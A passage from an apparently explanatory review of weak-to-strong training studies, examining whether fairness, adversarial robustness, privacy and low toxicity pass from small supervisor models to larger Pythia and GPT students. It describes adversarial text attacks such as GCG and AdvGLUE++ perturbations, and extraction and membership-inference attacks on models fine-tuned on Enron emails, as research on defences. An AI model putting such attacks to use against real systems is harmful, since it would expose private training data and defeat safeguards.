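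The hospital in the opening example could therefore have the small model label scans from the old machine, where its labels are good, and hope that pretraining helps the large model apply what it learns to scans from the new machine. Or it could use scans from the new machine and accept worse labels. Jeon and colleagues did not test the first option on ImageNet, where this would mean training a student on AlexNet's labels for clean photographs and testing it on corrupted ones. The better choice probably depends on how much the large model learned about such images in pretraining and on how consistent the small model's mistakes are.

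## Adversarial robustness: altered inputs in six language tasks

An attacker deliberately looks for a small change that keeps an input's meaning but makes the model's answer wrong. In one example from Wang and colleagues, GPT-4 misjudged the sentiment of a sentence after a single word changed from "experienced" to "skilled". In another, the typo "uernlated" for "unrelated" changed its answer about whether one sentence followed from another.

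Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness*, give the usual definition. Of all the permitted versions of an input x, the adversarial one gives the model f its highest loss:

x′ = the version in A(x) for which ℓ(f(x′), y) is largest

Here A(x) is the set of permitted versions and y is the right answer. For images, A(x) often contains every picture whose pixels each differ from the original by at most a small fixed amount. Text has no equally simple limit, so researchers permit typos and near-synonyms, which they hope will preserve the meaning. Because the definition depends on f, a text can be adversarial for one model but not for another.

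### Six tasks and five ways to alter a text

The altered texts in the Pythia study come from AdvGLUE++, which Wang and colleagues built for *DecodingTrust*. It covers six tasks:

- judging the sentiment of a film-review sentence (SST-2)
- deciding whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP)
- deciding whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI)
- deciding whether one text follows from another, in three datasets (RTE, MNLI and a version of MNLI with texts from other kinds of source)

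The two MNLI tasks have three possible answers and the others have two, so random guessing would be right about 44% of the time.

Wang and colleagues altered the texts with five programs. The last column shows how often texts made to fool a model called Alpaca also fooled GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, averaged over the two models and the six tasks.

| Program | Kind of alteration | Fooled the GPT models |
|---|---|---|
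| TextBugger | Typos | 30% |
| TextFooler | Words with similar embeddings | 42% |
| BERT-ATTACK | Words that the language model BERT finds likely in the context | 52% |
| SememePSO | Combinations of substitutes chosen with knowledge of word meanings | 44% |
| SemAttack | Changes optimised in several representations of meaning | 56% |

The programs searched for wording that changed the answers of three open chat models, none of them a Pythia model: Alpaca (7 billion parameters), Vicuna (13 billion) and StableVicuna (13 billion). Wang and colleagues started from 1,000 original texts for each large task. Five programs and three target models can produce up to 15 altered versions of each text, which would account for the roughly 15,000 examples in the largest tasks.

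AdvGLUE++ extends AdvGLUE, an older benchmark whose texts people had checked. *An LLM can Fool Itself* (2023) points out that AdvGLUE++ had no such filtering, so some alterations probably changed the meaning along with the wording. In those cases, a model that reads the altered text correctly is marked wrong.

Pawelczyk and colleagues averaged accuracy over all the tasks and models, which can hide large differences. On the texts altered to fool Alpaca, GPT-4 was right 77% of the time about sentiment but only 23% about pairs of questions.

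### What a fixed set of attacks can measure

Every model faces the same fixed set of texts, so the student can't look more robust than its supervisor just because someone attacked it less thoroughly. But these texts were made to fool Alpaca. A real attacker could search for changes that fool the student, and the student's accuracy could then be far lower.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Pythia models of many sizes as classifiers and attacked each one separately. The smallest, with 14 million parameters, is also the main supervisor in the Pythia study. Their strongest attack, GCG, adds ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of a text and improves them step by step, using the model's gradients to find promising replacements.

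The smallest model classified at least 86% of film reviews correctly before the attack. GCG then fooled it on almost all of the reviews it had got right, compared with less than 20% for the 12-billion-parameter model. But larger models were not always harder to fool. In spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and in a word-length comparison task, size made no apparent difference. A student's advantage on a fixed set of altered inputs might therefore disappear under an attack designed for that student. The comparison is indirect, since GCG adds new text and AdvGLUE++ mostly changes existing words.

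The scores on the fixed set are also surprisingly high. The supervisor, with 14 million parameters and no adversarial training, classified 71% of the altered texts correctly. GPT-4 averaged between 56% and 63%, depending on which of the three chat models the texts were made to fool. GPT-4 scored lower partly because it had no training on these tasks, and attacks on large chat models may not work well on a tiny classifier.

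Overlap between the training and test data may also have helped. Pawelczyk and colleagues divided each task's samples into three parts but don't mention keeping all versions of a text together. They used up to 10,000 samples per task, or about ten versions of each text in the largest tasks. If they divided these at random, there is about a 99% chance (1 − 0.6⁹) that the supervisor trained on at least one of the other nine versions of a test text, along with the right answer. It could then score well by recognising the text. Its labels on the transfer set would also be unusually accurate, leaving the student fewer mistakes to correct.

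### Training on altered inputs

The regulariser here is adversarial training, in which a model learns from altered inputs alongside clean ones:

loss = average over examples of [ (1 − λ) · ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · ℓ(f(x′), y) ]

The clean text and its altered version have the same right answer, y, and λ is the weight on the altered version's loss. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 90% on the clean text and 40% on the altered version, for losses of 0.11 and 0.92. With λ = 0.3, the combined loss is 0.7 × 0.11 + 0.3 × 0.92, or about 0.35, and almost four fifths of it comes from the altered version. With λ = 0, the loss is 0.11, so training hardly changes the model.

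Pawelczyk and colleagues chose λ = 0.3 for all the models as a compromise. Accuracy on clean text fell steadily as λ increased. Accuracy on altered text rose until λ reached about 0.4, then fell.

In standard adversarial training, researchers recalculate the attacks against the current model throughout training. This makes training much slower. Liu, Huang and colleagues cite an image model that takes one hour to train normally and more than 20 hours with adversarial training. Pawelczyk and colleagues avoided recalculating attacks by training on ready-made texts from AdvGLUE++. But the training and test alterations came from the same five programs, run against the same three chat models, so the scores measure robustness to familiar kinds of attack.

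Robustness to one kind of attack only partly carries over to others. Howe and colleagues found that training against GCG also protected models from a weaker attack, but training against randomly chosen tokens gave large models little protection from GCG. Models trained on attacks at the end of a text remained vulnerable to attacks at the beginning, regardless of model size.

When both models have the regulariser, the student uses the same loss with the supervisor's labels in place of y. In Pawelczyk and colleagues' printed formula, the supervisor labels the clean and the altered text separately. If an alteration makes the supervisor mislabel a text, the student learns the wrong label. A robust supervisor can therefore help the student by labelling altered texts more accurately, which it cannot do when the student trains only on clean texts.

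### Results in the three arms

The table gives the results for the main pair, a supervisor with 14 million parameters and a student with 410 million.

| Arm | Supervisor's accuracy on altered text | Student's accuracy on altered text | Passes the study's test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 71% | Above 71% | Yes |
| Supervisor-only regularisation | 78% | Better than without regularisation, but not above 78% | No |
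| Regularisation of both | 78% | Above 78% | Yes |

In the third arm, the student's lead was statistically significant, and the auxiliary confidence loss increased it. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that a 6.9-billion-parameter student also surpassed the 14-million-parameter supervisor in this arm. Clean accuracy fell by no more than 1.5% in any arm, as in the fairness experiment.

When the supervisor became more trustworthy, its student became more robust too, because it inherited part of the supervisor's improvement. The student's robustness started above 71% and ended no higher than 78%, so it gained less than the supervisor's 7 points. Adversarial robustness can look like the property that transfers worst because it is the only one that went from passing to failing, even though the student that failed was more robust than the one that passed.

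As with restyled text, a pass may reflect greater general ability rather than robustness. Suppose a supervisor answers 80% of clean texts correctly and an attack turns a tenth of those answers wrong, leaving 72%. If a student answers 84% correctly and the attack turns an eighth of those answers wrong, 73.5% remain. The student scores higher even though the attack changes a larger share of its correct answers. Howe and colleagues avoid this by counting only the examples that a model classified correctly before the attack.

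Their results also help explain why the student regains its lead when both models train on altered texts. Adversarial training helped large and small models by similar proportions, so a model that started with an advantage kept it. If this holds for students trained on imperfect labels, the student's lead should be roughly the same when both models receive adversarial training as when neither does.

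### Why clean labels carry little robustness

When only the supervisor is regularised, the student learns from clean text alone, much as in the restyled-text experiment. The supervisor's labels don't determine what the student should answer when the wording changes slightly.

A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose a film review has two features. The first, m, is its overall meaning, which is spread over too many words for an attacker to change easily. The second, c, is one telling word, such as "brilliant", which is easy to change. Each feature is +1 if it suggests a positive review and −1 if it suggests a negative one, and the two always agree in clean reviews. A model classifies a review as positive when its score is above zero.

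supervisor's score = 0.8m + 0.2c

student's score = 0.3m + 0.7c

| Review | m | c | Supervisor's score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, positive | +1 | +1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Clean, negative | −1 | −1 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Altered, positive | +1 | −1 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Altered, negative | −1 | +1 | −0.6 | 0.4 |

The student matches its supervisor on every clean review but gets both altered ones wrong. Labelling a million more clean reviews would not help, even if the labels included the supervisor's exact scores, because any two weights that add up to 1 fit them all.

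One altered review with an exact score is enough to determine the student's weights. If the student must also score 0.6 on the altered positive review, then w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₁ − w₂ = 0.6, so its weights must be 0.8 and 0.2, the same as the supervisor's. If the student has only the label "positive", it must still give more weight to the meaning than to the single word.

In real reviews, the two features sometimes conflict, as in "a brilliant cast, wasted". A robust supervisor's labels for such reviews can pass on some robustness, which would explain why the Pythia students gained part of the improvement.

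This explanation fits the results, but Pawelczyk and colleagues did not test it. The general point is well established, though. Liu, Huang and colleagues constructed a case in which a classifier has almost no loss on clean inputs and a large loss on slightly altered ones. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust SuperAlignment*, found a similar failure in weak-to-strong training of models that handle both images and text. The standard method passed on knowledge about clean inputs but usually failed to pass on adversarial robustness. They give the same reason, that altered inputs are normally missing when the strong model learns from the weak one.

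### Evidence from image distillation

In image models, training on clean data can sometimes transfer much more robustness than it does in the toy example. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) trained small students to match the output probabilities of larger teachers on clean pictures only, then attacked each model separately. The table gives accuracy under attack for students that all use the same small network, MobileNetV2. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and TRADES is a variant of adversarial training.

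| Teacher | Pictures | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ordinary training | CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet18, adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| WideResNet, adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 45.8% | 5.5% |
| WideResNet, TRADES | CIFAR-10 | 56.6% | 21.7% |
| WideResNet, adversarial training | CIFAR-100 | 28.4% | 1.3% |

The second student kept most of its teacher's robustness without seeing an altered picture. The third lost nearly all of its teacher's robustness, although its teacher was slightly more robust than the second student's. In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021), students reached nearly 40% accuracy under attack when the teacher had trained for 20 passes through the data, but 0% when it had trained for 200. Students also gained more robustness from matching the teacher's raw scores than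 from matching its probabilities, and for one teacher the difference was 25 percentage points. A teacher's outputs on unaltered pictures can evidently contain a lot of information about robustness, but students don't reliably learn it.

Robustness transferred more dependably in distillation when Goldblum and colleagues had the student classify altered pictures while the teacher saw only the clean originals. With the ResNet18 teacher, this raised the student's accuracy under attack from 38.2% to 50.2%, above the teacher's 44.5%. Weak-to-strong training could use the same method. Whoever alters a text knows the original, so the student could train on both versions with the supervisor's label for the clean one. Alterations would then no longer corrupt the labels, and even an ordinary supervisor might be good enough.

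Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, kept to clean pictures but added a penalty to the loss:

penalty = ‖ gradient of the student's loss − gradient of the teacher's loss ‖

Each gradient describes how a model's loss changes when the picture changes slightly. In the toy example, the two models' scores change at rates of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7), so comparing gradients would show the difference even on clean reviews. The penalty raised a student's accuracy under attack from 1.5% to 37.5% on ImageNet, and another student's from 6.0% to 17.8% on CIFAR-10. The method also worked on a student that was already pretrained, and students with more capacity did better, which is encouraging for weak-to-strong training. However, it needs the supervisor's gradients, which are impossible to calculate if the supervisor is a person.

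### The exception with a larger supervisor

Regularising both models did not always make the student more robust to adversarial inputs than its supervisor. When Pawelczyk and colleagues replaced the 14-million-parameter supervisor with a 70-million-parameter one, neither the 410-million nor the 1-billion-parameter student showed the expected improvement over it. The improvement did appear for fairness and for robustness to restyled text.

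The researchers suggest that the larger model may have enough capacity to become robust on its own, or that the difference in capacity affects how knowledge passes between the models. The first suggestion could explain why a better supervisor adds little, but a student that becomes robust on its own should still be able to beat its supervisor. The second is hard to assess without knowing how the difference matters. The 1-billion-parameter student is still about 14 times as large as the 70-million-parameter supervisor.

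A simpler possibility is that the larger supervisor was harder to outperform. Pawelczyk and colleagues report that supervisors with 70 million parameters were generally more robust than those with 14 million. If the students improved by less than their supervisors, their lead would shrink or disappear, as it did when adversarial training raised the smaller supervisor from 71% to 78%.

The larger supervisor could also have been a worse teacher. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2025) found that more robust teachers do not necessarily produce more robust students, an effect called robust saturation. The student's robustness depended more on how many of the altered images that fooled it also fooled the teacher. Weighting training examples based on this overlap made students more robust on three image datasets. *Toward Understanding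 Adversarial Distillation* (2026) argues that a robust teacher's guidance can distort what the student learns, and cites evidence that a very strong teacher can make its student overfit. The parallel with Pythia is loose, because these students were image models and this kind of distillation usually trains a student smaller than its teacher. The altered texts in AdvGLUE++ were also not designed to fool either the supervisor or the student, and the share that fools both could vary a lot between supervisor-student pairs.

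Comparing the students directly would separate the two explanations. If students of the 70-million-parameter supervisor are more robust than students of the 14-million-parameter one, the larger supervisor was a better teacher and was just harder to beat. If they are less robust, it was a worse teacher.

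## Privacy: extracting text from the Enron emails

Privacy is the only property that failed the Pythia study's test in all three arms. In each arm, the student reproduced more of its training text than the supervisor did. Larger models memorise more, which explains part of the difference. The researchers also checked each model for leaks of a different set of emails, and a regulariser that protects one set does not protect the other.

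Enron was an American energy company that collapsed in 2001, and its internal emails became public during the investigations that followed. The dataset contains more than 600,000 of them, some with phone numbers, credit card numbers or Social Security numbers. Pawelczyk and colleagues fine-tuned their models on a random sample of 10,000.

### Two kinds of attack

In an extraction attack, the attacker gives the model the beginning of a training text and lets it write the rest. The extraction rate is the share of the model's next k tokens that match the real text. Suppose an email reads, "Please call me on my mobile before noon today." The attacker enters "Please call me on", and the model continues with "my mobile after lunch today". Three of the five words match, so if each word is one token, the extraction rate is 60%.

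This rate includes correct guesses as well as memorized text. Many business emails end with "let me know if you have any questions", and a model can complete that phrase without having seen the email. A better language model guesses more words correctly, so the rate tends to rise with the ability that weak-to-strong training is meant to improve.

In membership inference, the attacker already has a text and tries to find out whether it was in the training data. The answer can be sensitive, for example if a hospital trained the model only on records of patients with one disease. Attackers usually look at the model's loss, because models tend to predict text better if they were trained on it. Researchers often summarise such an attack by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

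### Differential privacy

The regulariser in this experiment aims at differential privacy, which limits how much any single training text can affect the finished model. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains an email the other lacks. For every set S of possible models, training must satisfy:

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

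A smaller privacy budget, ε, means stronger protection. The number δ allows for a small probability that the protection fails, and it should be less than one divided by the number of texts, or less than 0.0001 for 10,000 emails. Pawelczyk and colleagues write the budget as λ, so a smaller λ means a stronger regulariser here, unlike in their other three experiments.

Suppose a model trained without Ann's email has a 2% chance of revealing her phone number, perhaps because the number follows a company pattern. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, training on her email can raise this chance to at most 2.72 × 2% + 0.001%, or about 5.4%. With ε = 10, the factor of 2.72 becomes about 22,000, so the limit is useless because it exceeds 100%.

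The same inequality limits membership inference. With ε = 1, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of the texts outside the training data can correctly flag at most about 2.7% of the texts in it.

### Clipping, averaging and adding noise

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, introduced the training method that the Pythia study uses, DP-SGD. It modifies stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training a model in small steps on random batches of examples. Each step has four parts:

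1. For every email in the batch, compute a separate gradient, the list of changes to the model's parameters that would best reduce the loss on that email.
2. Clip each gradient. If its length exceeds a limit C, shrink it to length C.
3. Average the clipped gradients.
4. Add random Gaussian noise to every entry of the average, then update the model.

The clipping rule is:

clipped gradient = g · min(1, C / ‖g‖)

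Here ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient g. The preprint of the Pythia study has "max" instead of "min", which would reverse the effect. The table shows both versions for C = 1.

| Length of the gradient | After the correct rule | After the printed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |

The printed rule enlarges small gradients and leaves large ones unchanged, so one unusual email could change the model by any amount, and no fixed level of noise would hide its effect. The printed rule is almost certainly a misprint. Abadi and colleagues divide the gradient by max(1, ‖g‖/C), which is the same as multiplying it by min(1, C/‖g‖), and *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) also gives the rule with "min".

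*How to DP-fy ML* (2023) stresses that clipping must come before averaging, because the limit must apply to each example. With a limit of C = 1 and a batch of 100 emails, one email can move the average by at most 0.01. Abadi and colleagues scale the noise to the limit. At a noise level of 4, the noise in each entry of the average has a standard deviation of 0.04, four times the most that one email can contribute. A change common to all 100 emails can be as large as 1, so it still stands out from the noise. The model can therefore learn how people write business emails while learning very little about any one email.

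Every training step uses up some of the privacy budget, and Abadi and colleagues also found a more exact way to calculate the total used. With 1% of the data in each batch, a noise level of 4, δ = 0.00001 and 10,000 steps, their method gives an ε of about 1.26, where the best earlier theorem gave 9.34. For the same training, this lowers the factor e^ε in the definition above from about 11,400 to 3.5.

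*Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that the noise DP-SGD adds often makes models much less accurate, and that computing a separate gradient for every example takes far more time and memory. DP-SGD can also amplify existing biases, so a more private supervisor could be less fair, but the Pythia study did not test for such side effects.

### Extraction rates

The table gives the extraction rates for the supervisor with 14 million parameters and the student with 410 million. Lower is better.

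| Regulariser | Supervisor | Student | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 45% | 27 |
| Supervisor only | 14% | 44% | 30 |
| Both models | 14% | 26% | 12 |

Making the supervisor more private lowered its extraction rate by 4 points and its student's by 1. Training the student with DP-SGD too lowered the student's rate by another 18 points, by far the largest improvement in the experiment, but the student still reproduced nearly twice as much text as its supervisor. Pawelczyk and colleagues also tried a membership inference attack, and the students were again not more private than their supervisors.

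The paper does not report the privacy budget, ε. An ε of 1 and an ε of 100 would both count as differential privacy, so the extraction rates are the only indication of how strong the protection was. The supervisor's rate fell by less than a quarter, which could mean that the budget was large or that most of the 18% consisted of predictable phrases, which DP-SGD is not designed to hide.

No student could have passed the study's test, even one that leaked nothing, because the ceiling was no more private than the supervisor.

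The ceiling leaks more than the supervisor, as one would expect from their sizes. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Pythia models on a million web texts and counted a text as memorised if the model, given 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly. The 12-billion-parameter model memorised 0.33% of the texts and the 1.4-billion-parameter model 0.17%. The larger model memorised about 80% of the texts that the smaller one did, along with many others.

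Factors other than model size also matter. In *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025), the best attack reached an AUC of 0.93 on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and 0.98 on a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 depended less on individual texts because its pretraining dataset was much larger. Size should matter more within a family of models that share the same pretraining data, such as Pythia.

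### Which emails the supervisor's guarantee covers

The supervisor and the student trained on different emails, and the researchers tested each model on its own.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Tested for leaks of |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Supervisor's emails | Supervisor's emails |
| Ceiling | Supervisor's emails | Supervisor's emails |
| Student | Transfer set, with the supervisor's labels | True text of the transfer set |

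Suppose a law firm uses DP-SGD to train a small model on its letters from 2020. The small model then labels the letters from 2021, and the firm trains a large model on those labeled letters with ordinary methods. The privacy guarantee covers only clients who appear in the 2020 letters. The small model never trained on the 2021 letters, and the large model trains on them without clipping or noise, so nothing protects the clients in them. If an attacker extracts a 2021 letter from the large model, that doesn't show that privacy failed to transfer from the small model, because the small model's guarantee never covered that letter.

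Pawelczyk and colleagues give this explanation for the result with supervisor-only regularisation. On this explanation, privacy differs from the other properties in the study. Fairness and robustness describe how a model treats new inputs, so the researchers could test all the models on the same new data. Privacy concerns a model's relation to particular training texts, so a test on different texts measures something different.

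It also explains why regularising the student helped so much. Applying DP-SGD to the student directly limited the influence of the transfer emails. The study didn't test a student trained with DP-SGD on an ordinary supervisor's labels, but such a student would probably have leaked about as much of the transfer set, because making the supervisor private doesn't protect those emails.

### Where the student's matching words came from

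Pawelczyk and colleagues do not describe how a model labels an email, and the meaning of the extraction rate depends on this. If the student trained only on the supervisor's labels, it is not obvious how it could reproduce 45% of the true text.

The supervisor may have read the beginning of each email and written its own ending, in which case the student would never have seen the true endings. The supervisor reproduced only 18% of the emails it had trained on, so its endings for unfamiliar emails presumably matched the true ones even less often. The student's other matching words would have to come from elsewhere, such as its better command of English or its pretraining.

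The supervisor could instead have taken each true email as input and given a probability for every possible next word. The student would then also have received the true text as input, but its targets would still have been the supervisor's predictions, not the words that actually followed. Training would have directly rewarded memorising the true words only if they were also among the targets, and that would be closer to ordinary fine-tuning than to training on a small model's labels.

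Pretraining is a likely source because Pythia's pretraining data, the Pile, includes Enron emails. *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022) lists 517,401 of them. If the Pythia study's count of more than 600,000 refers to the same email collection, most of the emails used for fine-tuning were probably already in the pretraining data. The body of each email is a separate document in the Pile, and some parts of the Pile are repeated to give them more weight (*The Pile*, 2021), so the models may have seen each email more than once.

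The much larger student could memorize more of this text than its supervisor, so part or all of the gap between 18% and 45% may predate the experiment. DP-SGD can't remove text a model has already memorized, because it only limits what the model learns during the training it is applied to.

Pretraining probably doesn't explain all of the extraction. The student trained with DP-SGD started from the same pretrained weights but reproduced only 26%, so ordinary fine-tuning must have contributed. It may have caused the student to memorise transfer emails, taught it the general style of Enron emails, or made emails from pretraining easier to extract. The noise added by DP-SGD could reduce all three effects.

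Pawelczyk and colleagues do not report two checks that would help show whether the models memorized the emails during pretraining or fine-tuning. One is to run the extraction attack on the pretrained models before fine-tuning. The other is to run it on the fine-tuned models, using Enron emails that were in neither model's fine-tuning data. If the student also reproduced about 45% of those emails, the extraction rate would be almost no evidence of leaks from the transfer set. Fine-tuning and testing on emails written after the Pile was assembled would avoid the problem.

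### When the guarantee carries over to the student

The Pythia study did not measure whether the student exposes the emails that the *supervisor* trained on. For a supervisor trained with DP-SGD, much of the answer follows from the post-processing rule, under which anything calculated from a differentially private result is at least as private as the result itself, as long as the calculation makes no further use of the private data.

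The proof is short. Fix the transfer set, the student's pretrained weights and all the random choices in the student's training. The supervisor then completely determines the student. For any set S of possible students, let T be the set of supervisors that lead to a student in S. Training on D gives a student in S exactly when it gives a supervisor in T, so:

P(student in S, given D) = P(supervisor in T, given D) ≤ e^ε · P(supervisor in T, given D′) + δ = e^ε · P(student in S, given D′) + δ

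The student therefore satisfies the definition of differential privacy with the same ε and δ as the supervisor. This remains true after averaging over the random choices, and it doesn't depend on the student's size, the number of labels or whether the labels include probabilities.

The law firm's large model is therefore as private about the 2020 letters as the small one, although the firm trained it without any privacy method. A privacy guarantee also passed from supervisor to student with supervisor-only regularisation, even though the two extraction rates are furthest apart in that arm. The published rates don't show this because they concern other emails.

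Several conditions have to hold:

- The private text must not reach the student by another route. If a client's reply from 2021 quotes a letter from 2020, the student trains on part of that letter directly. Email datasets are full of such quotations, so two sets can have no email in common and still share a lot of text.
- Developers must not use the private data to select transfer examples or choose settings for the student. Each use would reveal a little more about the data and would need to count towards the budget.
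- The budget must be small enough to mean something. The rule preserves ε, so a weak guarantee remains weak.
- The guarantee must apply to the right unit. DP-SGD normally protects single texts, not people. With δ = 0, a budget of 1 per email becomes a budget of 10 for someone with ten emails in the data, and the factor e^ε rises from 2.7 to about 22,000.

Pretraining limits the guarantee's practical value for the Enron emails. The guarantee concerns the difference between fine-tuning with and without an email, starting from the same pretrained weights. If the student has already memorized Ann's email from the Pile, the guarantee remains valid but gives her no practical protection.

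If the firm also trains the large model with DP-SGD, the 2021 letters get their own privacy guarantee. The small model's privacy budget covers a client with one letter from 2020, and the large model's budget covers a client with one letter from 2021. The two budgets add up only for text that appears in both years' letters.

### What students reveal about their teachers' data

Without differential privacy, distillation has no formal privacy guarantee, and the evidence comes from attacks. *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) showed that distillation alone offers only limited protection, although developers have often treated it as a privacy measure because the student never trains on the teacher's private data. Membership inference attacks on students could identify texts from the teacher's training data even when nobody had queried the teacher on those texts.

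This works because a training text also affects the teacher's answers to related inputs. Suppose a teacher has memorised Ann's phone number from a private email, and a transfer email contains the words "You can reach Ann on". If the teacher completes the sentence with the number, the student learns it from the label. Jagielski and colleagues' attacks were strongest when the teacher's and the student's data were similar, or when the attacker could plant examples in the teacher's data. Two random samples of one company's emails are very similar, so the Pythia study would be well suited to testing for this kind of leak.

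Zhang and colleagues extended the test to language models and six methods of distillation. They divided 11,000 instructions and answers into halves, trained a teacher on one half and used the other to train the students. They made sure the halves contained no duplicates or closely similar passages. The teachers had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and every student was smaller than its teacher. The researchers then tried seven membership inference attacks on the students, using 1,000 texts from the teacher's half and 1,000 that no model had trained on.

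Membership inference attacks reached an AUC of 0.64 to 0.83, depending on the distillation method, so every method leaked some information about data that the student had never seen. Students also reproduced 11.35% of the texts that their teachers had memorised. Membership inference worked best on open-ended tasks such as creative writing and brainstorming, while extraction worked best on classification and on questions about a given passage. A low score on one attack is therefore poor evidence of safety against the other.

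These teachers had overfitted badly, so they had a lot to pass on to their students. The best attacks on the teachers had AUCs between 0.93 and 0.98. Borkar and colleagues used far more data and trained the teacher, the student and a baseline on the same million texts. The baseline is a model of the student's size, fine-tuned without a teacher. The table gives the percentage of texts that each model memorised.

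| Family | Student | Baseline | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| OLMo-2 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 8.90 |
| Qwen-3 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 3.45 |

Every student memorised less than half as much as its baseline, though both had trained on the same texts. The Pythia student also predicted new text slightly better. Borkar and colleagues attribute the difference to the training targets. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes a model to give the actual next word a high probability, even when that word is hard for a small model to predict. A student trained on its teacher's probabilities can give such words a lower probability.

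One test isolated what came from the teacher by using only the 1,955 texts that the Pythia teacher had memorised and the baseline had not. The student reproduced 18 of them, or 0.9%. Including the texts that the baseline had also memorised, the student reproduced 694 of the teacher's 3,327 memorised texts, or 21%. Zhang and colleagues' figure of 11.35% also includes such texts, which a model may reproduce without having learned them from its teacher, so it is not directly comparable with the 0.9%.

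The 18 texts came from training on the teacher's probabilities. When the student trained instead on continuations the teacher wrote for each text, it memorised about as much overall, but the number of texts inherited only from the teacher rose to 50. Borkar and colleagues note that earlier work on machine translation, which also used text written by the teacher, found that students usually inherit their teacher's memorised examples.

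Borkar and colleagues could also predict which texts the student would memorise. A simple classifier that used the teacher's predictions and how well a text compresses found every memorised text in its test sets. Its error rate there suggests it would also wrongly flag about 2,000 texts in a million, few enough for a developer to discard. When the researchers removed the 706 texts that the student had memorised and repeated the distillation, the new student memorised only four others. A developer could try filtering a transfer set in the same way before training a large student.

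Cui, Zhang and Pei (2025), in *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation*, are less favourable to students and conclude that teachers protect their training data better. They ran up to three attacks on each of 12 pairs of published models and mostly found no significant difference in accuracy between teacher and student. In 7 of the 10 significant cases, the attack was less accurate on the teacher.

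The evidence for this is weak. An attack flags a text as training data when its score passes a threshold, and Cui and colleagues chose the thresholds at random. For the Llama models, nearly all the accuracies were between 49% and 52%, close to guessing. For BERT, some were around 10%, which doesn't mean the model is very private, since an attacker who reversed every answer would be right about 90% of the time. BERT's training texts were also books, while the texts from outside its training data were web instructions, so an attack could have told them apart by style.

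The most detailed comparison of a single pair, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion, has a similar problem. All the texts that the attack classified correctly only on the student were training texts, and all those it classified correctly only on the teacher were not. This would happen if the attack simply flagged more texts as training texts on the student. The first group made up 16.3% of the texts and the second 14.4%, so the attack was only 1.9 points more accurate on the student.

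### What changes when the student is the larger model

In weak-to-strong training, the small model has the private data, rather than the large model as in these distillation studies. This difference lowers the privacy risk in some ways and raises it in others.

A small supervisor memorises fewer texts, so its labels can leak less. The transfer set also makes leaks less direct. Borkar and colleagues had the teacher continue the beginnings of its own training texts, which is the surest way to extract memorised text. In weak-to-strong training, the supervisor labels other texts, and it repeats a private detail only where one of them prompts it to.

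However, a large student can retain more of what the labels contain. Borkar and colleagues' students did not memorise difficult texts, partly because they were too small to match their teachers' confidence. A student with 29 times as many parameters as its supervisor should easily match the supervisor's confidence, so this protection may largely disappear. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that smaller students leaked less than larger ones, although even their largest students were smaller than the teacher.

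Researchers could run the extraction attack on Pythia students, first with the emails used to fine-tune the supervisor and then with emails that neither model was fine-tuned on. A higher extraction rate on the supervisor's emails would show that the labels had passed on private text. If training the supervisor with DP-SGD reduced the difference, the student would have inherited the supervisor's privacy protection in practice as well as in theory.

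The reversal also saves computation. DP-SGD is computationally demanding for large models, but a developer whose private data are all in the supervisor's training set needs to run it only on the small model. The developer can then train the large model in the ordinary way on the small model's labels for public text, with the same privacy guarantee. An older method called PATE also combines distillation with a provable guarantee, but it needs an ensemble of teachers. If the transfer set is also private, as it was in the Enron experiment, the developer still has to make the large model's training private.

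## Toxicity and unsafe prompts: the GPT-1 and GPT-2 pilot

Unlike Pawelczyk and colleagues, Ye, Xiao and Hui (2025) tested whether a large model becomes less toxic when it learns from a small one. Their workshop paper, *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, first appeared in 2024. They used GPT-1 as the supervisor and GPT-2 as the student. OpenAI released these models in 2018 and 2019, so both are very old by the standards of 2026. In a separate task, the models had to recognise unsafe prompts. Students beat their supervisors in both tasks and in legal reasoning.

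### When the label is a piece of text

In the toxicity experiment, a model reads the first half of a sentence and writes the rest, so the supervisor's label is the text it writes rather than a class such as "positive". Ye and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-1 on real low-toxicity continuations, then had it continue new sentences. They trained GPT-2 on GPT-1's continuations and, as the ceiling, trained another copy of GPT-2 on real low-toxicity continuations.

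Training on text uses the ordinary loss of a language model:

loss = − sum over tokens of ln p(token | first half of the sentence, earlier tokens of the continuation)

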